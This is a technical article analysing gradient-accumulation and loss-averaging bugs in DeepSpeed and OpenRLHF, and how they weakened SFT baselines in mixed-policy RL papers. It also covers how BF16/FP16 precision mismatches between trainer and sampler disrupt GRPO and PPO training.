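| 3 | g1 + g2 + g3, stored | g1 + g3, not stored |
| 7 | g1 + … + g7, stored | g1 + g7, not stored |
| 8 | g1 + … + g8, sent to Adam | g1 + g8, sent to Adam |

Limozin and colleagues write in the body of their paper that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer, but in the abstract that the intermediate gradients were lost. The table follows the abstract and assumes that the rest of the routine matched the repaired source code DeepSpeed has since published, where the last gradient goes to Adam together with the stored sum. Adam would then have received two of the eight gradients.

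The gradient Adam received was therefore too small. The program divides each micro-batch's loss by eight so that the eight gradients sum to an average, but the faulty total included only two of them. If all eight gradients were identical, the faulty total would be a quarter of the correct length. If they were equally long but pointed in unrelated directions, it would be half, because the length of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of gradients, and √2/√8 = 1/2.

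Adam mostly corrects for this shrinkage, since it divides each step by the gradient's recent size. The loss of averaging probably did more harm. Averaging two gradients instead of eight doubles the noise relative to the signal, which roughly halves Adam's average progress per step for weights whose gradients are mostly noise. Much of the data also went unused. Limozin and colleagues trained for three epochs, and with eight micro-batches and random shuffling, an example would have a one-in-four chance of counting in each epoch, so about 42% of the examples would never influence the model.

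The bug produced no error message. The program still computed the loss on every micro-batch, so the logged loss curve looked plausible. The visible symptom was a low gradient norm, which is hard to notice without comparing it to another program's. According to the description of the fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the change that caused it. The bug nevertheless remained for about a year and a half. The fix's title mentions only the gradient norm, so a user skimming the list of changes could easily mistake it for a correction to the logs.

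Limozin checked the repaired version against DeepSpeed with the optimizer left on the GPU and against verl, which uses PyTorch's FSDP instead of DeepSpeed. Both matched the repaired version. The first comparison changes only where the optimizer runs, so the fault was in the CPU code.

### A mean of means

The other bug affects how the program averages the loss. SFT normally averages over all the answer tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. If micro-batch k has n_k answer tokens with a total loss of S_k, and there are K micro-batches, the two calculations are

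correct: ( S_1 + … + S_K ) / ( n_1 + … + n_K )

faulty: ( S_1/n_1 + … + S_K/n_K ) / K

If one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct average is (200 + 900)/1,000 = 1.1, but the faulty one is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5. The faulty average gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times as much weight as each token in the long one.

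The faulty formula gives a result that depends on which answers happen to share a micro-batch. This makes it a bug, whereas averaging by answer instead of by token is a legitimate choice. Suppose a batch has two answers of 100 tokens with a loss of 2.0 per token and two of 900 tokens with a loss of 1.0 per token. If each micro-batch gets one short and one long answer, the faulty formula gives 1.1. If the two short answers share one micro-batch and the two long ones share another, it gives 1.5. Splitting the work over a different number of GPUs also changes the grouping, since each GPU computes its own average first.

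Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code for pretraining, which packs texts into sequences of equal length. This makes all the n_k equal, so the two formulas agree. In SFT, answers differ in length, so the error affects almost every step.

The error had been public for some time. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found that training loss was always higher with more micro-batches when they kept the total batch size at 16. Researchers had seen the same gap when they accumulated gradients in FP32, which was evidence against the common explanation that rounding caused it. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was the cause.

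They also compared the weights of finished LoRA adapters with those from full-batch training. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty average produced distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286, which grew with the number of micro-batches. The error therefore changes the trained weights, but these distances don't measure whether it makes the model worse.

Unsloth's mathematical argument that the faulty loss is always higher needs a qualification. It assumes that every text has the same total loss, L, whatever its length. With two micro-batches of two texts each, containing A and B tokens, the faulty average then exceeds the correct one by

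L · (A − B)² / ( A · B · (A + B) )

which is never negative. Under this assumption, short texts have a higher loss per token. If they had a lower one, the error would go the other way. Swapping the losses in the example above, so that the 100 tokens average 1.0 and the 900 average 2.0, gives a correct loss of 1.9 and a faulty one of 1.5.

Hugging Face repaired its Transformers library within a day of Unsloth's report. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the new code adds up the token losses and divides by the number of tokens in all the micro-batches. The code now leaves the first token of each text out of the count because there is nothing before it to predict it from, so the count matches the number of predictions in the loss.

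Other libraries took much longer to correct the error. verl did so in November 2025, more than a year later, and Limozin and colleagues found that OpenRLHF and the popular fine-tuning library Llama-Factory still had it in 2026. They proposed a fix for OpenRLHF in which each GPU adds up its own token losses, divides by the token count across all GPUs, and multiplies by the number of GPUs. The multiplication cancels out the division that occurs when the software later averages the gradients across GPUs.

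### Why DPO escapes one bug but not the other

Each pair contributes a single number to the standard DPO loss, so n_k in the formulas above is the number of pairs in a micro-batch. The two formulas agree if every micro-batch holds the same number of pairs. The same is true for SimPO, length-normalized DPO and reward-model training on pairs.

Averaging the micro-batch means gives the wrong loss when micro-batches hold different numbers of pairs. This can happen with the last, incomplete batch of an epoch, or if a program fills each micro-batch up to a fixed number of tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has a single pair with a loss of 0.9 and another has three pairs with an average loss of 0.5. The correct loss is 0.6, but averaging the two means gives 0.7.

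Extra loss terms can also bring the error back. OpenRLHF lets users add an SFT loss on the preferred answer to DPO, which, according to the project, often makes training more stable. Averaging that term over tokens causes the same problem as in ordinary SFT, and so does averaging over tokens in PPO and GRPO. Limozin and colleagues had to correct the averaging in LUFFY's reinforcement learning code and in ReLIFT's SFT and reinforcement learning code before they could rerun the two methods fairly.

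None of this protects DPO from the optimizer bug, because DeepSpeed moves gradients to the CPU in the same way whether they came from example answers or preference pairs.

### What each repair was worth

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, on about 46,000 problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version with three seeds. The average covers six benchmarks, three of which appear here, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

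| SFT program | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer repair raises scores by about 5 points, far more than the variation between seeds. The benchmark evidence for the loss repair is weaker. Its gain of 0.8 points in the second row is no larger than the spread between runs. Its gain of 0.6 points on top of the optimizer repair is a little more convincing, because those runs vary less.

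The two bugs are easier to tell apart in the training curves. The optimizer bug shifted the average loss and lowered the gradient norm, while the averaging bug changed neither but made the loss fluctuate from step to step, as expected if the loss depends on which answers share a micro-batch.

The repaired OpenRLHF scores almost the same as verl, but a match like this can't rule out faults that both programs share. Before November 2025, for example, both averaged the loss incorrectly, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the error.

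### Why only the baselines suffered

The groups wrote their mixed-policy methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but trained their SFT baselines with other libraries. The optimizer bug therefore lowered the SFT baselines' scores without affecting the new methods. The baselines that added reinforcement learning after SFT also scored lower, because they started from the weakened SFT models. If the groups had trained everything in one library, the bug would have affected both the baselines and the new methods, though perhaps not equally.

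The published scores of LUFFY and ReLIFT both average about 52.6 on the six benchmarks in the ablation. That is more than 4 points above the faulty SFT baseline but more than 1 point below the repaired one, which has had no reinforcement learning.

For the full comparison, Limozin and colleagues followed SFT with 500 steps of GRPO. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge, which the training did not cover. The last column gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, on five mathematics benchmarks.

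| | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Repaired SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 | |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, published | | 59.5 | |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
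| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On math, the repaired sequence beats the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 points with Llama. SFT alone beats some of the mixed-policy methods with Qwen and all of them with Llama.

The size of the Llama gap is weak evidence of the bugs' effect, because Limozin and colleagues didn't train a Llama model with the faulty software for comparison. They attribute the gap to Llama's weaker grounding in mathematics. After SFT, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%, since a model that rarely solves a problem has little to learn from.

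The prompt may also explain part of the Llama gap. Earlier groups used a simplified chat template for Llama, reporting that the model couldn't follow the full instructions. Limozin and colleagues used the full template, which their SFT model followed without trouble. The full template may have lowered scores in the reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT, which had no separate SFT stage to teach the format. But SRFT and Prefix-RFT scored only slightly higher with the simplified template, so the template can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points.

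### How well the conclusion holds up

Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five rival methods, with one seed each, and both scored below their published results. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower, and ReLIFT averaged 2.0 points lower on the five of six mathematics benchmarks for which its developers published scores. LUFFY's shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the three-seed averages for the repaired baselines varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The new implementation or the evaluation probably differed from the original.

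Even by their published scores, LUFFY and ReLIFT are well below the repaired sequence. The 3.8-point lead over SRFT also relies on SRFT's published score, so it compares evaluations by two different groups. The LUFFY reruns suggest that two groups' scores for the same method can differ by that much. A lead of this size would be more convincing if Limozin and colleagues had rerun SRFT too.

SRFT also keeps a 2.6-point lead in the subjects outside mathematics. Most of the lead comes from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the repaired baseline scored 40.6. It led by about 1 point on each of the other two tests. The repaired baseline's GPQA score varied by 1.8 points between seeds, so noise in a single run could explain some of the lead but probably not all of it.

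Hyperparameter choices can also weaken a baseline. SRFT's developers trained their SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's, a batch twice as large and a linear schedule instead of a cosine one. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this recipe, it averaged 48.3 on the six benchmarks of the ablation, compared with 53.8 for LUFFY's settings. The 5.5-point difference is almost exactly as large as the combined effect of both bugs, but it came from ordinary hyperparameters that a reader could find in the paper. The test changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

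With the better-tuned baseline, SRFT's advantage over SFT alone shrinks to 2.1 points. Limozin and colleagues put the original advantage at 7.6 points, but they calculated it from their own reproduction of the weak baseline. The SRFT paper reported a score of 49.7 for that baseline, so its published advantage was about 6.2 points on these benchmarks. By either figure, most of the advantage came from the choice of baseline.

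The main comparison isn't equal in computation either. All methods had 500 steps of reinforcement learning, but the usual sequence also had an SFT stage, and its answers were longer. By the paper's formula, the full sequence took about 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. To address this, Limozin and colleagues also trained a short version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate. It took 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations and scored 55.6 in mathematics, still 2.4 points ahead of SRFT. The short run is better evidence for the usual sequence than the full run's 57.0, because it wins with less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT.

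The number of papers the optimizer bug affected is less certain. LUFFY is known to have used the faulty configuration, and Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, which can run the same DeepSpeed code, but its settings have not been released. HPT says only that it followed earlier work as closely as possible. Limozin and colleagues assume that the bug was present in these two. They identify tuning as the weakness in SRFT's baseline.

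The evidence strongly supports the claim that the published comparisons were unfair. It supports somewhat less strongly the claim that SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the better method, because a mixed-policy stage might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the groups they criticize didn't report testing it because they were proposing an alternative to the two-stage sequence.

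### DPO on the same optimizer path

The optimizer bug would have affected any DPO run that combined a DeepSpeed version from after the September 2024 change and before the repair, ZeRO stage 1 or 2, an optimizer on the CPU, and at least three micro-batches per update. If the table of eight micro-batches above is right, a run with two would have lost nothing, because the first and last gradients make up the whole sum. TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory can all run DPO with these settings. DPO users also have a reason to keep the optimizer on the CPU, since a reference model loaded during training takes up GPU memory that the optimizer would need.

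The DPO example in OpenRLHF's manual avoids the bug because it uses ZeRO stage 3 and keeps the optimizer on the GPU. Each batch has 256 pairs and each micro-batch has one, so with eight GPUs, each would process 32 micro-batches per update. If a user with less memory switched to stage 2 and moved the optimizer to the CPU, the faulty code would pass on only two of each GPU's 32 gradients, which cover 16 of the 256 pairs. The example trains for one epoch, so the other 240 pairs in every batch would have no effect on the model.

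It is hard to predict how much this would harm the model, and we can't assume the effect would be the same 5 points as in SFT. An undertrained DPO policy stays closer to its reference model, which usually means it has learned less from the preferences. But if the learning rate or the number of steps was too high to begin with, losing most of the gradient might improve the result.

The bug could distort comparisons between preference methods in the same way as comparisons with mixed-policy training. If researchers ran DPO in TRL with the optimizer on the CPU and PPO in verl, only DPO would lose gradients. Using one codebase for both methods would not fully solve the problem. Suppose SimPO, which has no reference model, fits four pairs on a GPU at a time, while DPO fits two. With 32 pairs per GPU in each update, SimPO has 8 micro-batches and DPO has 16. The bug would discard three quarters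 of SimPO's gradients and seven eighths of DPO's.

The bug can also affect a study that starts from an SFT model trained with the faulty code, since both the policy and the reference model begin weaker than they should. Comparing two preference methods from the same weakened model is still reasonably fair, but each method may seem to add more than it would to a well-trained model, because part of the gain could come from making up for missed SFT.

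The usual check for a DPO run, that its first loss is ln 2, can't detect the optimizer bug because the fault occurs after the loss is correctly computed. A better test is to make one update from the same weights and data with the optimizer on the CPU and again with it on the GPU, then compare the new weights. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* used this kind of comparison for a related bug, which dropped every gradient except the last when a program handled accumulation itself instead of leaving it to DeepSpeed. In a small network with a learning rate of 0.001, the largest difference between weights was 0.002 before the fix and less than 0.00000001 after it. The 0.002 difference is consistent with Adam, whose first step moves most weights by about the learning rate, so a weight that moves in opposite directions in the two runs ends up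 about twice that far apart.

Keeping the optimizer on the GPU doesn't rule out this kind of error. A proposed fix for DeepSpeed describes a bug in ZeRO stage 1 with BF16, present in versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10, that leaves the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs. The resulting error, as a share of the update's gradient, is

(number of GPUs − 1) / (number of GPUs) × 1 / (number of micro-batches)

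With eight GPUs and eight micro-batches, the share is about 11%. It falls as the number of micro-batches rises, so two runs with the same total batch size can produce different results because one splits its batch into smaller micro-batches.

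## Number formats in online reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO need a sampler to generate answers during training, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. The importance ratio in PPO and GRPO may divide a probability from the trainer by one from the sampler. In April 2026, researchers at Hugging Face showed that a difference in number format between the trainer and the sampler can stop a model from learning even a trivial task.

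In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) tested an asynchronous version of GRPO, in which the sampler keeps generating answers while the trainer updates the weights. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with a reward of minus the answer's length in tokens, so the best policy is to produce the EOS token immediately, for a reward of −1. A working implementation should make clear progress within 100 steps, but the reward stayed near −100 with the trainer in FP32, its default, and the sampler in BF16.

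They then varied the formats and the learning rate:

| Stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Sampler | Learning rate | Did the model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | no |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | no |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | yes |
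| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | yes |

In the second row, the trainer is more precise than the sampler, and the model fails to learn. Either lowering the trainer's precision or raising the sampler's fixes this. TRL's older, synchronous GRPO trainer succeeded and failed under the same settings as the newer one.

Dirhoussi and colleagues conclude that training fails when the trainer and sampler use different formats and the learning rate is too low to overcome the difference. That doesn't explain the failure in the fifth row, where both use BF16. That setup probably failed because it had no FP32 copy of the weights, so rounding discarded most updates, as it can in DPO. A tenfold higher learning rate fixed both failing setups, but probably for different reasons.

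### How a precision gap triggers clipping

To find out what went wrong in the second row, the researchers split the logarithm of the importance ratio into two parts:

log ρ_t = c_t + g_t

c_t = (BF16 log-probability under the current weights) − (log-probability stored by the sampler)

g_t = (trainer's log-probability under the current weights) − (BF16 log-probability under the current weights)

The first part, c_t, is the change in the policy since it generated the answer, plus any small difference between the two programs' BF16 calculations. The second part, g_t, is the precision gap. Both of its terms use the same weights, so only the number format can make them differ. Measuring the two parts took one extra BF16 forward pass per batch.

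With a BF16 trainer, the gap was exactly zero at all 100 steps. With an FP32 trainer, it averaged 0.076 in size and reached 3.05 for single tokens. The real change averaged about 0.035 early in training and was smaller than the gap for the first few steps.

If a token has a positive advantage and a gap of 0.25, its ratio is e^0.25, or about 1.28, even if the policy hasn't changed. With ε = 0.2, PPO's objective for this token is flat above a ratio of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage also loses its gradient if its gap is below log 0.8, or about −0.22.

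A gap that stays inside the limits does much less harm. The token's gradient is then

A_t · ρ_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

so a gap of 0.1 makes it about 10% too large, but it still points the right way.

The researchers call the harmful case "phantom clipping". At the third step, when the policy had barely changed, the run with the FP32 trainer clipped 13.5% of tokens and the run with the BF16 trainer clipped 1.0%. In their summary, the researchers estimate that phantom clipping removes about 18% of the gradient signal. This is probably too high, because the estimate includes tokens beyond either limit, although each token can lose its gradient at only one of them. It also exceeds the 15.5% of tokens that the failing run clipped on average for any reason.

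Rare tokens have the largest gaps. If δ_v is the rounding error in the network's score for token v, the error in the log-probability of token a is approximately

δ_a − Σ_v π(v) · δ_v

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the sum is almost equal to δ_a and the two terms nearly cancel. For a rare token they don't. After 50 steps, the gap was about 0.02 for common tokens and between 0.5 and 1 for those with log-probabilities below −20.

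A failing run can't easily recover, because the policy generates its own training data. If an update doesn't improve the policy, the next batch of answers is no better than the last. Both runs changed the sampler's log-probabilities by about the same amount per step, but the changes in the run with the BF16 trainer were 5.5 times as effective at making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

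### Explanations that failed

Before the researchers suspected phantom clipping, they thought the trainer's FP32 gradients might be wrong for a model that generates text in BF16. To test this, they kept the FP32 gradients and changed only the ratio, fixing it at 1 in one run and calculating it from BF16 log-probabilities in another. Both runs learned, and each step improved the policy 16 to 19 times as much as in the failing run, so the FP32 gradients were not the problem.

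A second possibility was that the gap weighted tokens incorrectly. The gap, g, multiplies each token's contribution by e^g, and it was slightly larger for tokens with positive advantages, so the program might have reinforced good answers too much and discouraged bad ones too little. If so, the average weight should have been clearly higher in the failing run than in the successful one, but it was only slightly higher, at −0.24 compared with −0.26.

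The most convincing test was to raise ε from 0.2 to 10. The gap still affected the ratio and the gradient, but almost no tokens reached the limit, and the model learned about as well as with matching formats. Two other versions of the loss also worked. Both treated each token's weight as a constant and took the gradient only through the token's log-probability.

The gradients also fit this account, though less clearly. When clipping was left out of the calculation, the gradient in the failing setup pointed in almost the same direction as one without the gap (cosine similarity above 0.95). With clipping included, the similarity fell to between 0.55 and 0.73. But the second comparison also used a reference gradient with no importance ratio, so clipping may not explain the whole drop.

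Removing the clip isn't a safe general remedy. When the ratio was fixed at 1, the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the answers reached 8.5, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary BF16 run. This hardly matters on a task with one obvious best answer, but with a learned reward model, such large changes could let the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Dirhoussi and colleagues recommend FP16 for both programs, or BF16 arithmetic with FP32 weights, which is more widely supported.

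### Rounding weights on the way to the sampler

Even when trainer and sampler use the same arithmetic, the sampler doesn't receive the exact FP32 weights. The program rounds them to BF16 when it copies them over, so a weight changes in the sampler only once its updates add up to half the distance to the next BF16 value. If every update has the size of the learning rate η and the same direction, this takes about

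|w| / (256 · η)

updates. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.01 needs 39 updates and a weight of 0.1 needs 391. Over 100 steps, no weight larger than about 0.026 changes in the sampler.

In the Hugging Face runs, about 1% of weights changed at the first step. Over the whole run, an average of 0.29% changed per step with the BF16 trainer and 0.24% with the FP32 trainer. These rates are too close for this truncation alone to explain why only one run learned. But it may have widened the precision gap, because an FP32 trainer uses the exact weights while the sampler uses rounded ones. The spread of the gap grew almost sixfold in 50 steps.

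The delay also slows learning when the trainer and sampler compute identical log-probabilities. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, modified a trainer and a sampler until their log-probabilities matched bit for bit, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, keeping FP32 weights in the optimizer throughout. After the first four updates, 1.16% of the rounded weights had changed in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16. The FP16 run reached each level of reward in fewer iterations.

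They also simulated formats with the range of BF16 but more fraction bits. Each added bit made learning faster, and with 10 fraction bits, as many as FP16 has, the reward curve closely followed FP16's. This is good evidence that coarse rounding causes the delay.

Doubling the learning rate brought BF16 up to the speed of FP16, but at high rewards the policy had drifted about 1.5 times as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, gave the same speed with little extra drift. Both the trainer and the sampler had to use it. When Nazemi and colleagues applied it to the sampler alone, the reward levelled off well below that of FP16.

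### Why SFT escapes

SFT can have the same gap between an FP32 trainer and a model that people later run in BF16, but there it does little damage. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the example tokens, so over N tokens

FP32 loss = BF16 loss − (1/N) · Σ g_t

The gap only adds a small term to the loss. Its effect on the gradient is an average of many small errors, which Dirhoussi and colleagues expect to largely cancel. There is no limit for the gap to cross, so no token drops out. The training examples are also fixed, so one poor update doesn't spoil the data for the next. DPO on a fixed dataset has the same two advantages.

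PPO-based RLHF has neither, but whether rounding can cause clipping depends on where the program gets the denominator of the ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* makes the distinction clear by splitting the ratio into two factors, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

(trainer now / sampler then) = (trainer now / trainer then) × (trainer then / sampler then)

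The asynchronous trainer at Hugging Face clipped the full ratio of the trainer's current probability to the sampler's original one. Other programs have the trainer recompute the old probabilities with the weights that wrote the answer, and clip only the ratio of its current probabilities to those. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) point out in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that this second ratio starts at exactly 1 even if the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, so the gap can't cause clipping before the first update. However, the answers still come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating, and nothing in the loss corrects for the difference.

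### Switching both programs to FP16

Half a year before the Hugging Face study, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributed a different failure to BF16. When the trainer and sampler both used BF16 in its experiments, the model learned well at first, but its performance later collapsed. Two programs that run the same model in BF16 still round at different points, and the differences add up over a long answer. With FP16, the mismatch between trainer and sampler over whole answers was about 24 times smaller.

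FP16 alone doesn't make the model noticeably better. Before any training, Qi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and it scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. Any larger difference after training must therefore come from the training.

They designed a test that a sound algorithm should pass. From a standard set of mathematics problems, they kept the 1,460 that this model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Because the model could solve every problem but none was trivial for it, training accuracy should approach 100%. They counted an algorithm as passing if its training accuracy settled above about 95%.

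In BF16, GRPO's accuracy on the training problems peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, another training library, and then collapsed. A correction that reweights each token for the mismatch raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed later. A correction that reweights whole answers kept training stable, but it learned slowly and reached at most 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024. In FP16, the simplest method tested, a plain policy gradient with an importance ratio, beat all of these BF16 methods. FP16 training reached 99% on the training problems and 39% on AIME 2024.

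The advantage of FP16 also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, and with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In BF16, LoRA training collapsed after about 600 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps. The FP16 runs stayed stable.

Qi and colleagues also tried mixed formats. A BF16 trainer with an FP32 sampler was fully stable even though the formats differed, which limits the lesson one can draw from the Hugging Face table. The FP32 sampler removes the sampler's share of the rounding error. They also compute both probabilities in the GRPO ratio with the trainer, so the mismatch couldn't cause phantom clipping. But generation in FP32 took almost three times as long, so this remedy is impractical.

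FP16's drawback is its narrow range. Very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the update and lowers the factor. Nazemi and colleagues had frequent overflows in early FP16 experiments with a 397-billion-weight model, even with a factor of only 1,024.

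Gradients can also be extremely small. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, gives a range of 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, with most below 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would have to be scaled up about 6 million times to reach it. Adam's ε can also suppress gradients this small. With verl's default ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would move by only a millionth of the learning rate at each step. MiniMax lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵, which would increase the step to about 91% of the learning rate.

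### When BF16 works and FP16 fails

The choice of format looks less decisive in later experiments. In the GRPO experiment in *Relax*, the average gap between trainer and sampler was 7.7 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, and the reward turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30. But the BF16 run didn't collapse, and the two runs' final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

FP16 doesn't always prevent a collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics, and the FP16 runs collapsed much as the BF16 runs did. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals kept both stable. The mismatch between training and inference grew as training became unstable and stayed small when updates were small, so Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to how the optimizer updates the weights.

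A higher learning rate fixed the Hugging Face run and a lower one fixed Zhang's models because the runs had failed in different ways. The Hugging Face model never started to learn, since the real changes in its policy were too small compared with the precision gap. Zhang's models learned for hundreds of steps before noisy gradients began to damage them.

Nazemi and colleagues reused the 1,460 problems from Qi's test and found that BF16 training collapsed only when the sampler used TorchInductor, a compiler that fuses GPU operations. Turning it off slowed each step by less than 2%. Ke and colleagues also kept BF16 training stable on four models by making the trainer round at the same points as the sampler. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compared the two formats and stayed with BF16, using FP32 for the same small set of operations in the trainer and the sampler.

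Coarse rounding and differing kernels therefore seem to cause this kind of collapse together. The kernels make the two programs disagree, and BF16 makes the disagreement much larger. Removing either cause can be enough, which is why Qi and colleagues could fix the problem with FP16 and others could fix it without changing the format.

### An FP32 output layer

A remedy that takes less compute is to use FP32 only for the output layer, which computes the score of every token in the vocabulary. These scores can be large, and BF16 rounds large numbers coarsely. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so a score of about 20 can be off by 0.06. For a rare token, that error alone would change the probability by about 6%.

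MiniMax's developers found that the reward failed to grow because the trainer and sampler computed different probabilities for the same tokens. They checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to large values at the output layer. Computing that layer in FP32 raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from somewhere in the 0.90s to at least 0.99, and the reward then increased. They had not seen the problem in smaller models with a conventional design.

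Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the effect on an 8-billion-weight model that learned mathematics. They fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems solved, R, after an amount of computation C:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, B is the curve's steepness, and C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain. The ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with an FP32 output layer. Three runs of the final recipe suggest an error margin of about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The ceiling is extrapolated, so it is less certain than a score measured at the end of training.

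The gain from using FP32 in the output layer largely disappeared in the final recipe, ScaleRL. The 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well with only the output layer returned to its original precision, but a larger mixture-of-experts model still benefited from FP32.

Phantom clipping may explain part of this pattern. The original setup used the clipped loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, and computed the importance ratio by dividing the trainer's probability by the sampler's. ScaleRL uses CISPO, a loss that MiniMax introduced, which caps the importance ratio but keeps every token's gradient. CISPO resembles the altered losses that worked despite the precision gap in the Hugging Face experiments. Khatri and colleagues report large gains from FP32 with GRPO- and DAPO-style losses and attribute them to reduced numerical instability, but they didn't measure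 how many tokens were clipped because of rounding.

The benefit also depends on the model. *Tmax* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, found an FP32 output layer crucial for Qwen 3.5 but not for Qwen 3, whose log-probabilities already agreed well without it. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training collapsed despite an FP32 output layer.

### Speed, final quality and the ranking of methods

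The evidence is strongest that number formats affect stability and speed. A poor combination of formats can stop learning completely or contribute to a later collapse, and models often learn faster in FP16 than in BF16 at the same learning rate. As with DPO, tuning the learning rate for each format would shrink that difference.

When BF16 training stays stable, its final results are usually close to those of FP16. In *Relax*, the two formats earned nearly the same rewards, and Nazemi and colleagues found that BF16 usually caught up with FP16 on AIME later in training. The main evidence that precision can also affect final quality in a run that hasn't collapsed comes from Khatri and colleagues, who found a higher performance ceiling with an FP32 output layer.

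Number formats can change a comparison between algorithms. On Qi's test, the methods differed widely in BF16 but were almost indistinguishable in FP16. The BF16 ranking mostly reflected how well each method tolerated the mismatch between training and inference. A researcher who tested a new correction only in BF16 could mistake that tolerance for better learning. Qi and colleagues also had to fix verl's version of the GRPO variant they used, because it normalized the loss incorrectly.

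Khatri and colleagues saw a similar change. In their first comparison, CISPO reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO. Within the full ScaleRL recipe, which includes the FP32 output layer, the two ceilings were similar and CISPO was mainly more efficient. The recipe also changed several other things, so the output layer may not be the reason the gap narrowed.

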